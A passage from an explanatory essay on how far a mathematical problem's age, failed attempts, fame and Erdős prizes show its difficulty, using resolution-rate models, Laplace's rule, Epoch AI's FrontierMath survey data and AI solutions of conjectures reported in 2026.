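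Few mathematicians would deny that problems differ enormously in difficulty, so the chance of solving one in a given year very likely declines somewhat as it ages. The lists can't show how steep the decline is. With a = 1 and b = 50, a third of problems are still open after 100 years, compared with 37% if the rate is a constant 1% a year. After 150 years, the figures are 25% and 22%. The two curves separate clearly in the first few decades, where Hisano and Sornette suspected that their list was missing many conjectures, and again after about 250 years, where there are hardly any conjectures to count.

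The resolution rate also depends on how much people work on a problem. An easy problem that nobody works on has a low rate too, so the old problems left on a list include both hard and neglected ones. Separating them would require measuring the effort spent on each problem rather than the years it has been open.

### From slow to impossible

The Gamma distribution gives every problem some chance of resolution, however small. It can't represent a problem that is out of human reach, so the strong version of the argument must also assume that some problems are. Suppose 10% of new problems are out of reach and the rest follow the example with a = 1 and b = 50. After 100 years, all the unreachable problems are still open, along with a third of the others. The unreachable ones then make up 0.10/(0.10 + 0.30) = 25% of the open problems. After 200 years they make up 36%.

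So someone who starts by giving a problem a 10% chance of being out of reach should raise that to 25% after a century and 36% after two. Even after two centuries, the problem is more likely than not to be within reach. If reachable problems are instead solved at a constant rate of 1% a year, the figures are 23% and 45%. The 10% starting figure is an assumption, and nobody knows the true one.

### Forecasting from age and nothing else

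Some people have tried to settle the value of b without any data on conjectures. In a December 2019 blog post, *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, the computer scientist Richard Lipton and his co-blogger Ken Regan discuss one way, which starts from the Doomsday Argument, usually applied to the future of humanity. If someone comes across a conjecture at a random moment in its life, there is a 75% chance that the moment falls in the first three quarters of that life. In that case the conjecture will stay open for at least another third of its present age.

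The Doomsday rule gives a conjecture that is 87 years old a 75% chance of lasting another 29 years. A constant resolution rate of 1% a year happens to give the same answer at that age. The two approaches diverge for older conjectures, because the predicted wait grows with age under the Doomsday rule but not under a constant rate. At 100 years, the rule gives a 67% chance of lasting 50 more years, and the constant rate gives 61%. Lipton's post has a much larger gap, 67% against 36%, because it uses a rate of 2%. In Hisano and Sornette's work, 2% is the growth rate of the number of new conjectures, and the resolution rate is 1%.

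The Doomsday rule is the falling-rate model with a = 1 and b shrunk to zero. It makes age as informative as it can be when a = 1, but it does so by assuming that we encounter the problem at a random point in its lifetime. Lipton admits that his own encounter with P versus NP wasn't random, since he heard about the problem within months of Cook's 1971 paper. If it had been, the rule would have implied that the problem would almost certainly be solved by now.

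Laplace's rule of succession is an older method of the same kind. After n trials without a success, it gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace’s rule of succession performs* (Sempere, 2023) counts each year that a conjecture has been open as one failed trial. A conjecture from 1970 was 52 years old in 2022, so the rule gives it a 1/54 (1.9%) chance of being resolved in the following year and a 5.4% chance within three years.

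Most of the terms cancel when the yearly chances of failure are multiplied, so a conjecture of age n lasts s more years with probability (n + 1)/(n + 1 + s). This is the falling-rate model with a = 1 and b = 1. Taken literally, it implies that half of all conjectures are resolved in their first year. Sempere notices this problem and suggests adding "pseudo-counts", which can act as imaginary past failures. Adding 49 imaginary failures would give b = 50, as in the table above.

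Laplace's rule also implies that every conjecture will eventually be resolved, because the chance of lasting s more years shrinks to zero as s grows. In 1932 J. B. S. Haldane proposed a variant that amounts to starting with even odds that the event will never happen. For a conjecture that has been open for 52 years, the variant gives a 53/54, or 98%, chance that it will never be resolved. That figure is implausibly high, again because of the first year. The variant assumes that half of the solvable conjectures are resolved in that year, so one that lasts 52 years looks very unlikely to be solvable. With the same even odds but b = 50, the figure is 67%. The conclusion one draws from the same 52 years therefore depends heavily on how quickly one expected solvable problems to be resolved.

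### The experiment on 206 conjectures

In November 2022, Sempere set up a test using Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in mathematics. He removed entries that would be too hard to date or follow, kept 206 conjectures, and published the data as *Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival* (2022). Some of the dates are approximate. Where several problems are equivalent, he used the date of the oldest version, which makes some conjectures look older and lowers their forecast chances of being resolved.

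He then simulated how many of the 206 would be solved. The averages in the table come from the check figures in his code, *Calculating the Laplace probability for unsolved mathematical conjectures*. The last column gives the expected number at Hisano and Sornette's constant rate.

| Deadline | Laplace's rule, average | Laplace's rule, 90% range | Constant 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 10.7 | 6–16 | 6.1 |
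| Late 2027 | 17.2 | 11–24 | 10.0 |
| Late 2032 | 31.2 | 23–40 | 19.6 |

Laplace's rule gives the higher forecast because most of the listed conjectures are not very old. Under the rule, the yearly chance of a solution drops below 1% only after a conjecture has been open for about a century. Sempere promised to count the solved conjectures after three, five and ten years, and said that a result outside the 99% range would make him more sceptical of using the rule in arbitrary domains. The first count was due around the end of 2025, but he does not appear to have published it.

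Then came the AI solutions of 2026. A prediction market offers a convenient list for judging their effect, because its creator fixed the names beforehand. Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* names 129 conjectures that Wikipedia listed as open on 1 August 2025. By early December 2026, people and AI systems had resolved at least five of them:

- the Riemann hypothesis;
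- the Jacobian conjecture, about when a map built from polynomials has an inverse of the same kind, in three or more dimensions;
- the invariant subspace problem;
- Sendov's conjecture, about the roots of polynomials;
- the Petersen colouring conjecture in graph theory.

At 1% a year, the expected number over those 16 months is 1.7, and the chance of five or more is about 3%. One of the five is the Jacobian conjecture, which is still open in two dimensions. Without it the count is four, and the chance of four or more is about 10%. This is suggestive but not overwhelming, and anyone making the comparison in December 2026 already knew that the year had been unusual.

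The famous problems are stronger evidence. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result on 20 November, the same day that Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Both problems are among the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000, and six of the seven were still open at the start of 2026. If each of those six had a 1% chance of being solved in a given year, two or more would be solved in the same year about once in 700 years.

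Some of the oldest problems were resolved before younger ones. The Riemann hypothesis was 167 years old when it was resolved, and the Jacobian conjecture was 87. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, dates the Jacobian conjecture to 1939, although the headline calls it "century-old". In the example with b = 50, a 167-year-old problem has an average resolution rate of under 0.5% a year. One such solution does not refute a rate that low, but the rate assumes that methods stay roughly the same. Years of human failure are much weaker evidence about whether a new kind of solver will succeed than about whether more years of the same effort will.

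Fully checking the forecast for late 2027 would require going through all 206 conjectures, but a crude estimate is possible. If the 206 have been resolved at the same rate as Manifold's 129 since August 2025, about eight have been resolved in that time. At 1% a year, about six more would have been resolved before then. The total of about 14 is already within Sempere's range of 11 to 24, with a year to go.

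Even an exactly correct forecast would be only weak evidence for Laplace's rule. Under the rule, each open conjecture's rate of resolution declines slowly, so if the count comes out right because AI suddenly raised that rate, the rule will have been right by accident. The simulated ranges are also too narrow, because Sempere's code simulates each conjecture independently, while a better AI model raises the chances for many conjectures at once. The forecast for 2032 has the same problem and could easily turn out far too low.

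The count for late 2025 would be a cleaner test, since all five solutions on Manifold's list came in 2026. Sempere also suggested taking Wikipedia's list as it stood in 2015 and checking how many of its conjectures had been resolved by 2018 and 2022, but he didn't do it because it would take too long. That test could still be run, and it would cover seven years of almost entirely human work.

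## What counts as an attempt, and what failed attempts show

A problem's yearly resolution rate is the product of two numbers. If people make a serious attempts on it each year, and each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, then

λ = a × p.

How long the problem is likely to stay open depends only on λ. Premise 3 of the argument from failed attempts, that many capable people seriously tried, is about a, while the conclusion that the problem is hard is about p.

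Suppose that an easy problem is tried once a century on average, and whoever tries it succeeds, while a hard problem gets ten attempts a year, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success. Both problems have a λ of 0.01 per year, so each has a 37% chance of still being open after a hundred years, and age alone doesn't show which is harder. But if both are still open after a century, the hard problem will have had about 1,000 failed attempts and the easy one none, because the first attempt would have solved it.

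A new solver's chances also differ greatly between the two problems. If someone as able as the earlier solvers makes one attempt at every problem on a list with fifty of each kind, they will solve all fifty easy ones and have a 95% chance of solving none of the hard ones.

The number of attempts on a problem can change for non-mathematical reasons. Quanta Magazine reports that in August 2025, Thomas Bloom's colleagues suggested that he let visitors comment on the Erdős problems on his site. He added the feature with code from ChatGPT, a community formed, and activity grew steadily, though the difficulty of the problems had not changed.

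### Counting attempts

Nobody keeps a register of failed attempts, and a mathematician who spends three months on a problem and gets nowhere usually has nothing to publish. The only way to estimate the number of attempts is to ask people who know the field. Epoch AI did this for FrontierMath: Open Problems, which began in January 2026 as a pilot with 14 problems and grew to 50 in July. The mathematicians who contributed problems estimated how many people had seriously tried each one. Their estimates for the pilot ranged from 2–4 mathematicians to 50–100, according to the launch post, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*.

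The survey answers for two of the pilot problems show that we can infer little from a problem's fame. One problem, described in Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois*, is to find a polynomial whose roots have a particular set of symmetries, the Mathieu group M23. The other, described in Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, is to find large collections of sets that avoid a certain pattern.

| Estimate | M23 polynomial | Hypergraph problem |
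|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians highly familiar with it | about 100 | about 10 |
| Mathematicians who seriously tried it | 5–10 | 5–10 |
| Time an expert would need | 3–12 months | 1–3 months |
| Notability of a solution | Major advance | Moderately interesting |

Roughly 100 people knew the M23 problem well, ten times as many as knew the comparison problem, but the estimated number who had made a serious attempt was the same for both. At least 90 of the people who knew the M23 problem had never seriously tried it, so using familiarity to estimate effort would have overestimated the effort at least tenfold.

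These are counts of people, and one person can try many times. The hypergraph problem comes from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who failed to solve it then. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that they have failed in several attempts since. Counting people may still be better, because a person's later attempts tend to reuse ideas from the earlier ones.

A count of failed attempts also doesn't show which approaches people carried through. When GPT-5.4 Pro solved the hypergraph problem, Brian said he had wondered whether the same approach might work, "but it seemed hard to work out". His failures were therefore weak evidence about that approach.

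Failed attempts by AI systems need the same scrutiny. In January 2026 Epoch gave the pilot problems to GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, and in some cases the model recognised the problem as open and gave up, which would not count as an attempt if a person did it. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, by July each model got four runs per problem, with up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) of output per run. Four runs are few enough that a model with a 25% chance of solving a problem on each run would fail all four about 32% of the time.

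### Guessing how long a solution would take

Epoch also asked contributors to guess how long the mathematician best suited to the problem would need to work on it full time to have a 50% chance of solving it. The answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. In a footnote, Epoch says contributors warned that these guesses were quite possibly "no better than noise", but adds that such a large range should give at least a bit of information.

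That depends on the size of the errors. The longest guesses are more than a hundred times the shortest. If every guess were within a factor of ten of the truth, the two extremes would still be in the right order, though many in between might not be. If the guesses were just noise, their wide range would not help.

Comparing the guessed times with the numbers of attempts gives a rough consistency check. If five ideally suited mathematicians had each worked independently on the M23 problem for the guessed time, the chance that all of them would fail would be only 3%. For ten, it would be 0.1%. Yet the problem was open, so perhaps the guess was too low, or the people who tried were less well suited to the problem or made the same mistakes.

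A simpler explanation is that most of the attempts were short. If six months of work gives a 50% chance of success, and progress is equally likely in any week, a two-week attempt has about a 5% chance. Five such attempts would all fail 77% of the time, and ten would all fail 59% of the time, so a run of failures is unsurprising. A "serious attempt" can mean two weeks or two years of work, and each counts as one attempt.

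### Notability and difficulty

Epoch sorts its problems into four tiers, which many readers will take for levels of difficulty. They are levels of notability, meaning how much mathematicians would care about a solution:

- **Moderately Interesting:** somebody posed the problem at least ten years ago, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. It has connections to broader questions but is no priority for a large research programme.
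- **Solid Result:** a strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical work were of this calibre, though few people outside the subfield would engage with it.
- **Major Advance:** the median person in a broad area such as number theory would take note and probably learn the outline of the solution.
- **Breakthrough:** the median mathematician in any area would want to know, and the result could be among the best of the year.

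Only the lowest tier's definition mentions past attempts, and it requires attempts by just two teams. Epoch AI didn't always hold to that standard during the pilot. It dropped the hypergraph problem in July 2026, after AI had solved it, explaining that the problem had never been notable enough, regardless of the solution's merits. A conjecture from 2019 would also have failed the ten-year requirement.

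A problem can be more or less difficult than its notability suggests. A solution to the M23 problem was a potential major advance, and Epoch AI recorded one in August 2026, by a team of people working with AI. Epoch AI's *Book Ramsey Numbers* describes a moderately interesting problem in graph theory, based on an upper bound from 1978, which was still unsolved in late September. Notability and difficulty are probably still connected, because mathematicians prefer to work on problems they would be proud to solve. A notable problem that is still open has therefore usually survived more attempts than an obscure one of the same age, although the M23 and hypergraph problems are exceptions.

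When a problem asks for a better value than the current record, Epoch marks it as solved at the first improvement, because the new record typically hasn't had as much attention as the old one.

### What three failures show, and what sixty show

Suppose that a person starts with even odds that a problem is out of human reach and that, if it is within reach, each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success. After n failures, the probability that it is out of reach becomes

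1 / (1 + 0.95ⁿ).

Three failures raise the probability from 50% to 54%, and sixty raise it to 96%. If each of the two teams that Epoch's lowest tier requires counts as one failed attempt, the probability rises to 53%. At the upper end of the contributors' estimates, 50 to 100 failures raise it to between 93% and 99%.

In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, Dan Romik of UC Davis calls a problem's being open a "strong, honest signal" of difficulty. The signal is honest because nobody designed these problems to be hard for a test. Its strength depends on the problem, and it is weak for one that only two teams have tried. Bloom, who is also on the editorial board, is more cautious. He hopes that serious study means the problems are at least somewhat difficult, but writes that mathematicians have often misjudged difficulty, and often learned this when someone found a surprisingly simple proof.

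Bloom's point suggests that the attempts may not be independent. Everyone who tried the problem may have believed the conjecture and looked for a proof when it was false, or used the standard tools of one field when the solution needed tools from another. Suppose there is a 30% chance that, if the problem is within reach, all the attempts share a blind spot of this kind and are bound to fail. The probability that n attempts on a reachable problem all fail is then

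0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95ⁿ,

and this replaces 0.95ⁿ in the formula above.

| Failed attempts | "Out of reach" if attempts are independent | "Out of reach" with a 30% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 54% | 53% |
| 10 | 63% | 58% |
| 30 | 82% | 69% |
| 60 | 96% | 75% |
| 100 | 99% | 77% |
| Any larger number | approaches 100% | never above 77% |

With the blind spot, sixty failures raise the probability that the problem is out of reach to only 75%, and no number of failures can raise it above 77%. Extra attempts can rule out bad luck but not a mistake they all share. If the chance of a shared blind spot is b, failures can multiply the odds that the problem is out of reach by at most 1/b. When b is 30%, even odds become at most 10 to 3, or about 77%.

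After sixty failures, most of the 25% chance that the problem is within reach comes from the possibility of a shared blind spot (22.5%), while plain bad luck accounts for 2.4%. One more attempt of the usual kind has about a 0.12% chance of success. An attempt by someone without the blind spot, but otherwise no better, has about a 1.2% chance. So when a newcomer solves a problem after sixty experts have failed, it may be because the newcomer worked differently, not necessarily because they were more able.

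The 30% is an assumption. Nobody has measured the true figure, which surely varies between problems. Sixty attempts by people trained in one tradition over one decade are more likely to share a blind spot than sixty attempts spread over several fields and three generations. But the ceiling never disappears, and even a 5% chance of a shared blind spot keeps the answer at or below about 95%.

Attempts can also fail because there is nothing to find. Many of Epoch's problems ask for an object with certain properties, and such an object may not exist or may be too large for a computer to check. Epoch estimates that the share of its problems that can't be solved as stated is very likely at least 10% and "probably (hopefully)" under 40%. Sixty failures to find an object should count as evidence that it doesn't exist, as well as evidence that it is hard to find. If it doesn't exist, the failures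 aren't evidence of the limits of human mathematicians, since no other solver would have found it.

### When a reputation keeps people away

These calculations treat the number of attempts as given, but that number depends on how hard the problem looks. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, an article about the cycle double cover conjecture in graph theory, Andrew Sutherland of MIT suggests that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. The problem then stays open partly because people have stopped trying, and its growing age seems to confirm that it is hard.

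In the formula λ = a × p, this means that a falls while p stays the same. If a new problem gets two attempts a year at first, and that number halves every twenty years as its reputation grows, people would make about 58 attempts in total. Half would come in the first twenty years, and fewer than two would come after the first century. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the problem has a 56% chance of never being solved, although at a steady two attempts a year it would take fifty years on average to solve. A second century without a solution would be almost no evidence of difficulty, because hardly anyone would be trying.

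The Riemann hypothesis was an extreme case. In August 2026, three months before it was proved, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described it as so unapproachable that most serious mathematicians would never try it, because they thought they would be wasting their time. The million-dollar prize had evidently not changed this. The hypothesis says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. According to the article, Anthropic's researchers told a version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it, but even the model soon dropped the problem. It worked instead on the share of those zeros that can be proved to lie on the line, and raised the proven minimum from 41.6% to 67.2%. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, saw no way to get from this result to the hypothesis itself. Much work near a famous problem is like this, and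 not all of it should be counted as attempts on the problem.

Avoiding a problem can still be a sound judgment. A specialist who looks at every known method, sees where each one fails and decides not to start has in effect made a short attempt, and that decision is some evidence that the problem is hard. A student who avoids the problem because everybody says it is hopeless adds no evidence. A list of open problems doesn't show which of these reasons kept people away.

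Some problems deter people because they are tedious. One example is describing the absolute Galois group of the 2-adic numbers. The 2-adic numbers are a number system in which two whole numbers are close together if a high power of 2 divides their difference, and the group encodes all the ways of enlarging that system by adding roots of polynomials. Mathematicians had explicitly described the corresponding group for every odd prime, using four generators and the relations between them, but the case of the prime 2 had been open since 1982.

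David Roe proposed this problem for Epoch's benchmark. In Epoch AI's *The absolute Galois group of Q2*, he said he thought it was hard largely because the answer was "likely to be messy" and did not expect a solution to require major conceptual advances, which he hoped would make it a good target for AI. The last major work on describing such groups dated from the 1980s. Epoch AI's *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of Q₂* credits the first solution to Claude Fable 5, in June 2026. Roe and David Turturean later wrote up a full proof, and one of them called the problem "basically attention-bottlenecked".

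The problem was about 44 years old, which would be strong evidence of difficulty if people had worked on it throughout. For most of that time, almost nobody seems to have tried it. The prospect of a long, messy calculation was a real obstacle, since such work takes months and may earn little credit. That helps explain why people didn't try, but it is little evidence of what would have happened if they had.

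### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Computer scientists have gone further and used failed attempts as evidence that a mathematical statement is true. If many able people have looked for a fast algorithm and failed to find one, perhaps none exists.

The standard example is 3-SAT. An instance is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables. Each condition has the form "a or b or c", where a, b and c are each a variable or its negation. The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies all the conditions. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. An algorithm that took n² steps, or n to any other fixed power, would prove that P equals NP.

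The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, rules out much slower algorithms too. Lance Fortnow describes it in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, as the hypothesis that for some constant c > 0 every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps. Each additional variable would multiply the running time by at least a fixed factor.

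The case that these problems are hard rested largely on failed attempts to find faster algorithms. Beame (2024), in *CSE 599I Course Notes*, noted that after more than fifty years of researchers' best efforts, the best algorithms for them "barely improve on brute force". He thought it reasonable to conjecture that these algorithms reflect the problems' true difficulty.

Gasarch had been more explicit about how thin this evidence was. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), he published notes that he had written about two years earlier on why people believed four such statements. For P ≠ NP he gave the failed attempts ("not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting"), his own opinion, and a theorem. The theorem, by Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin, implies that a fast algorithm for satisfiability would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, which Gasarch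 found more persuasive than the failures. For the other three statements he had no such theorem, which left the failed attempts and his opinion. The three were ETH and these two:

- **3SUM:** deciding whether three numbers in a list of n add up to zero takes essentially n² steps.
- **APSP:** finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points takes essentially n³ steps.

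All three were false, and Gasarch wrote on 1 November 2026 that they "had a bad month". Anthropic had obtained an algorithm for 3SUM that takes about n^1.9992 steps, and one for APSP with whole-number distances that takes about n^2.9995. OpenAI had refuted ETH. But Gasarch also noted that a fourth favourite of his, the Unique Games Conjecture, about problems that are hard even to solve approximately, had been proved true.

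OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in about

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for every constant c, and ETH is false. It shrinks extremely slowly, though. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant hidden in the O set to 1, the exponent is still equal to n at 65,536 variables. It falls to half of n only at about 10⁷⁷ variables. With constants like these, no experiment on formulas of a practical size would have hinted that such an algorithm existed, however many people ran one.

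Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports a separate refutation of ETH. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. By 28 October, Fortnow had pointed to two follow-up proofs, by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, that aimed for simplicity. A month after the first announcements, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported an elementary refutation.

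A shared blind spot explains these events much better than bad luck does. If the failed attempts over the 27 years since 1999 had been independent, each with a tiny chance of success, two AI companies would have been unlikely to succeed in the same month. The simple versions of the proof show that the idea was not too complicated for people to have had, but they don't show that people had come close, because simplifying a proof is easier than finding one.

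There had also been fewer attempts to refute ETH than its fame suggested. Fortnow explains that researchers studied it mainly because it implied that many other problems were hard. Papers that assume ETH to prove something else don't count as failed attempts to refute it, however many there are.

The 3SUM conjecture had a better record in one respect. Gasarch counts 15 to 20 problems that are equivalent to 3SUM, in the sense that a substantially faster algorithm for any of them would give one for all. Anyone who worked on one of these problems was in effect attempting the others too, which should have made a shared blind spot less likely. The conjecture was still false, though by a small margin. For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent reduces the number of steps by about 1%, ignoring constant factors.

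So the failed attempts gave a roughly correct idea of how fast these problems could be solved, but suggested the wrong exact limit. Nobody has found an algorithm for 3SUM that is much faster than n², P versus NP is still open, and Fortnow notes that OpenAI's method gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem. A long search that finds nothing is good evidence that large improvements are hard to find, but much weaker evidence that not even a tiny one exists, which the three conjectures required.

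Gasarch suggests replacing refuted conjectures with weaker ones, for example that no algorithm solves 3SUM in substantially fewer than n^1.5 steps, "at least until AI gives" a slightly faster one. Every human failure to beat n² is also evidence for this weaker conjecture, because an algorithm that beat n^1.5 would also beat n². But there is no comparable record of failed attempts to beat n^1.5 by the AI systems that refuted the n² conjecture.

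## How problems come to be on lists of open problems

People who cite a problem's age or its failed attempts usually found it on a list. The open problems on a list are not a typical sample of the problems mathematicians have posed. Quickly solved problems leave the list or never reach it. Which of the others become well known depends on fame, prizes and the compiler's taste.

### Why slow problems fill a list

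Suppose mathematicians pose r problems of some kind every year, and each stays open for T years on average. The problems posed in one year then stay open for a combined total of rT years, so once the number of open problems levels off, it is about rT.

Now take 100 new problems a year, half of which last 2 years on average and half 100 years:

- fast problems open at any moment: 50 × 2 = 100
- slow problems open at any moment: 50 × 100 = 5,000

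Slow problems make up half of the problems posed but 5,000 of the 5,100 open problems, or 98%. In the same way, long-stay patients can fill most of a hospital's beds even if most people admitted go home the next day.

The figure assumes that people have posed problems at a steady rate for centuries. If the number of new problems instead grows by 2% a year, as Hisano and Sornette found for their list of conjectures, recent problems make up a larger share of those still open. With constant resolution rates of 50% a year for fast problems and 1% for slow ones, the ratio of fast to slow problems still open is then 1/(0.5 + 0.02) to 1/(0.01 + 0.02), and slow problems still make up about 95% of the open ones.

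Being on a list of open problems is therefore already strong evidence that a problem is slow, and its age adds little. In the steady example, a problem picked at random from the list has a 98% chance of being slow. Learning that it has been open for ten years raises the chance to 99.3%.

Erdős's own questions are an extreme case because he died in 1996, so even the newest are about 30 years old. Under the constant-rate model, a problem with a resolution rate of 0.5 per year has about one chance in three million of staying open that long. Bloom's list no longer shows such problems as open, though it still includes many of them as resolved.

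But a slow problem may be neglected rather than hard. Suppose that 10 of the 50 slow problems posed each year are hard and 40 are neglected, and that both kinds stay open for 100 years on average. The list will then hold 100 fast problems, 1,000 hard ones and 4,000 neglected ones, so 98% of the problems on it will be slow but only 20% will be hard.

A problem can also be both neglected and hard. In the early 1930s Erdős conjectured that however someone labels the whole numbers with +1 and −1, they can get a total as far from zero as they like by choosing a number d and adding up the labels of d, 2d, 3d and so on to a suitable stopping point. About fifty years later, Erdős wrote in *Some of my favourite problems which recently have been solved* (1982) that this conjecture "has never been seriously attacked". Its age was therefore no evidence of difficulty at that time. People did attack it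 later, and it turned out to be hard, with Terence Tao proving it in 2015.

### Which conjectures people remember

Someone who asks how long conjectures last will think first of the famous ones. *Reflections on the Millennium Problems* (Trefethen, 2026) gives two of the usual examples, Fermat's Last Theorem, which took from 1637 to 1994 to prove, and the Poincaré conjecture, from 1904 to 2002. Conjectures that last only a year or two seldom become famous as conjectures. In 1932, for example, Erdős conjectured that for any point inside a triangle, the distances to the three corners add up to at least twice the sum of the distances to the three sides. Louis Mordell proved it in 1934, and mathematicians now call it the Erdős–Mordell inequality, so someone listing famous conjectures would probably leave it out.

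Memory can distort a list in either direction, as Bergal noted of the AI Impacts data. Suppose people have solved 60 of 100 conjectures of the same age. If everyone remembers the 40 open ones but only half of the solved ones, the resulting list is 57% open, and conjectures seem to take longer to solve than they do. If solutions make conjectures memorable, and people remember all 60 solved ones but only half of the open ones, the list is 25% open. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and it probably varies from list to list. Only the first effect can distort a list made solely of open problems, such as the one the Clay Mathematics Institute announced in 2000.

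A problem can also stay famous after the reasons for its fame have weakened. Trefethen argues that three of the Clay problems, including the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP, became challenges partly because of their possible quantitative or practical consequences, and that each lost a good deal of that importance as the years passed without a solution. All three stayed famous anyway, and part of the reason must be that they stayed open. Where that is so, a problem's fame and its age are largely the same evidence, and citing both counts it twice.

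### What an Erdős prize measured

Erdős's prizes seem to avoid this difficulty, since he often offered a prize before a problem became famous. The custom came from the Polish cafés where mathematicians challenged one another before the Second World War. *90+ years of the Scottish Book* (2026), a history of the notebook in which mathematicians in Lwów recorded their problems, describes a prize of a kilogram of pork fat for a problem posed in 1940, during the Soviet occupation. Someone other than the author offered a bottle of wine for another problem, and many problems had no prize.

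Erdős offered money for solutions to some problems, and the amount depended largely on how hard he expected the problem to be. *Some of Erdős' unconventional problems in number theory, thirty-four years later* (2013), by the number theorist Gérald Tenenbaum, lists five criteria for a good problem that Erdős favoured in a 1995 conversation. One was the expected difficulty of the solution, "which Paul liked to measure in dollars". In Quanta Magazine's *Cash for Math* (2017), his friend Ronald Graham describes how Erdős chose an amount. Erdős would say that he had thought about a problem for a while and didn't see how to solve it, and that it might be a $25 problem or possibly a $100 one.

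A prize from Erdős was at first evidence that one exceptionally good solver had tried the problem and failed, though he may not have spent long on it. The prize also reflected how much he cared about the answer, and sometimes which answer he wanted. For Problem #74, about infinite graphs, he offered $500 for a proof and only $250 for a counterexample.

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether larger prizes went with longer waits. A few cases give some idea of what such a study might find:

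| Question | Prize | Offered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colouring problem about infinite orderings | $20 | 1954 | Solved within months |
| The next case of the same problem | $250 | Soon afterwards | Solved in 1970 |
| Unit distances in the plane | $300, later $500 | 1982 | Disproved in 2026 |
| Large gaps between consecutive primes | $10,000 | By 1982 | Paid by 2017 |
| Evenly spaced numbers in any set whose reciprocals have an infinite sum | $3,000 | By 1982 | Still open in August 2026 |

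The problem with the smallest prize was solved first, but the $300 problem was still open when the $10,000 one was solved. Graham told Quanta Magazine that Erdős thought the $10,000 offer was perhaps a bit rash. Five cases are too few to settle the matter, especially since most come from a paper Erdős wrote mainly about recently solved problems.

In 1998 Graham and Fan Chung published a book of about 200 of Erdős's problems in graph theory, and by 2017 they had paid prizes for only three. This suggests slow progress but does not give a resolution rate, because they would not have paid for solutions to problems without a prize.

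A proper study would have to account for changes in Erdős's offers, since Bloom shows the highest value when there were several. A problem that stayed open for decades gave Erdős more chances to raise the prize, so high prizes would go with long waits even if his first estimates of difficulty were worthless. The study would also have to adjust for inflation, which may explain much of a rise. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) report in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that the prize for that problem rose from $300 in 1982 to $500 in 1995. American consumer prices rose by about 58% in those years, so most of the increase only kept up with inflation.

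Prizes also attracted effort. The Combinatorics Foundation, the charity that now honours Erdős's rewards, describes them on its page *Erdős Problems* as one of the ways he got people to work on his questions. Endre Szemerédi won $1,000 in 1974 for a theorem about evenly spaced numbers, and according to Graham he took up the problem because he could use the money. Extra attempts can lead to a harder problem being solved as quickly as an easier one, so a study that found no link between prizes and how long problems took to solve would not show that Erdős had misjudged their difficulty.

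### Questions that Bloom's site revived

Most of Erdős's questions had no large prize to attract people, and many were hard to find. Even Problem #1, a 1931 question that he called perhaps his first serious problem, did not appear in print until the 1950s. Until then, almost nobody could have tried it except Erdős, the people he talked to, and anyone who thought of it independently, as Leo Moser did.

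Bloom's site made such questions easy to find. Erdős posed Problem #1102, about whole numbers not divisible by any square larger than 1, in 1981. In October 2025 Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service support and had almost completed a master's degree in mathematics, left the first comment on its page. By early November he had made progress without AI, as Quanta Magazine reports, and was discussing the argument with Tao. Posting the problem where interested people could see it had led to more progress in a few weeks than in most of the previous 44 years.

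AI systems have since multiplied this attention. In The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, the mathematician Daniel Litt contrasts people who pursue a few questions out of curiosity with AI systems that work through whole lists. He calls the change "a vast expansion of the attention aimed at mathematical problems". A forgotten question can now go from no attempts to hundreds within a year of being added to the list, and its recorded age does not show when those attempts were made.

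Bloom objects to using the whole list of Erdős problems as a benchmark. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the problems vary hugely in difficulty, importance and how much effort people had already put into them. Many of those that AI solved were obscure problems that mathematicians had forgotten until the list's website popularised them, and the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. A system that solves 5% of the list may have solved problems that nobody had tried or problems that had defeated specialists, and its score would be the same in either case. Epoch AI adds that the name "Erdős problem" wrongly suggests a uniform standard, as "Millennium Prize Problem" does.

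After reports of AI solving simple problems from his site, Bloom noticed some mathematicians making the opposite mistake and becoming dismissive of all the problems there. On 16 April 2026 he published a list of his ten favourites to show that people had studied many of Erdős's questions intensively for decades. It included the unit distance problem, which OpenAI's model solved about a month later. Adamczewski and Bloom name that problem, #146 and #183 as famous problems that had been the subject of numerous papers before AI solved them. So the objection applies to the list as a whole and to totals computed from it, but it does not show that any particular solution was easy.

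### What remains when the neglected problems go

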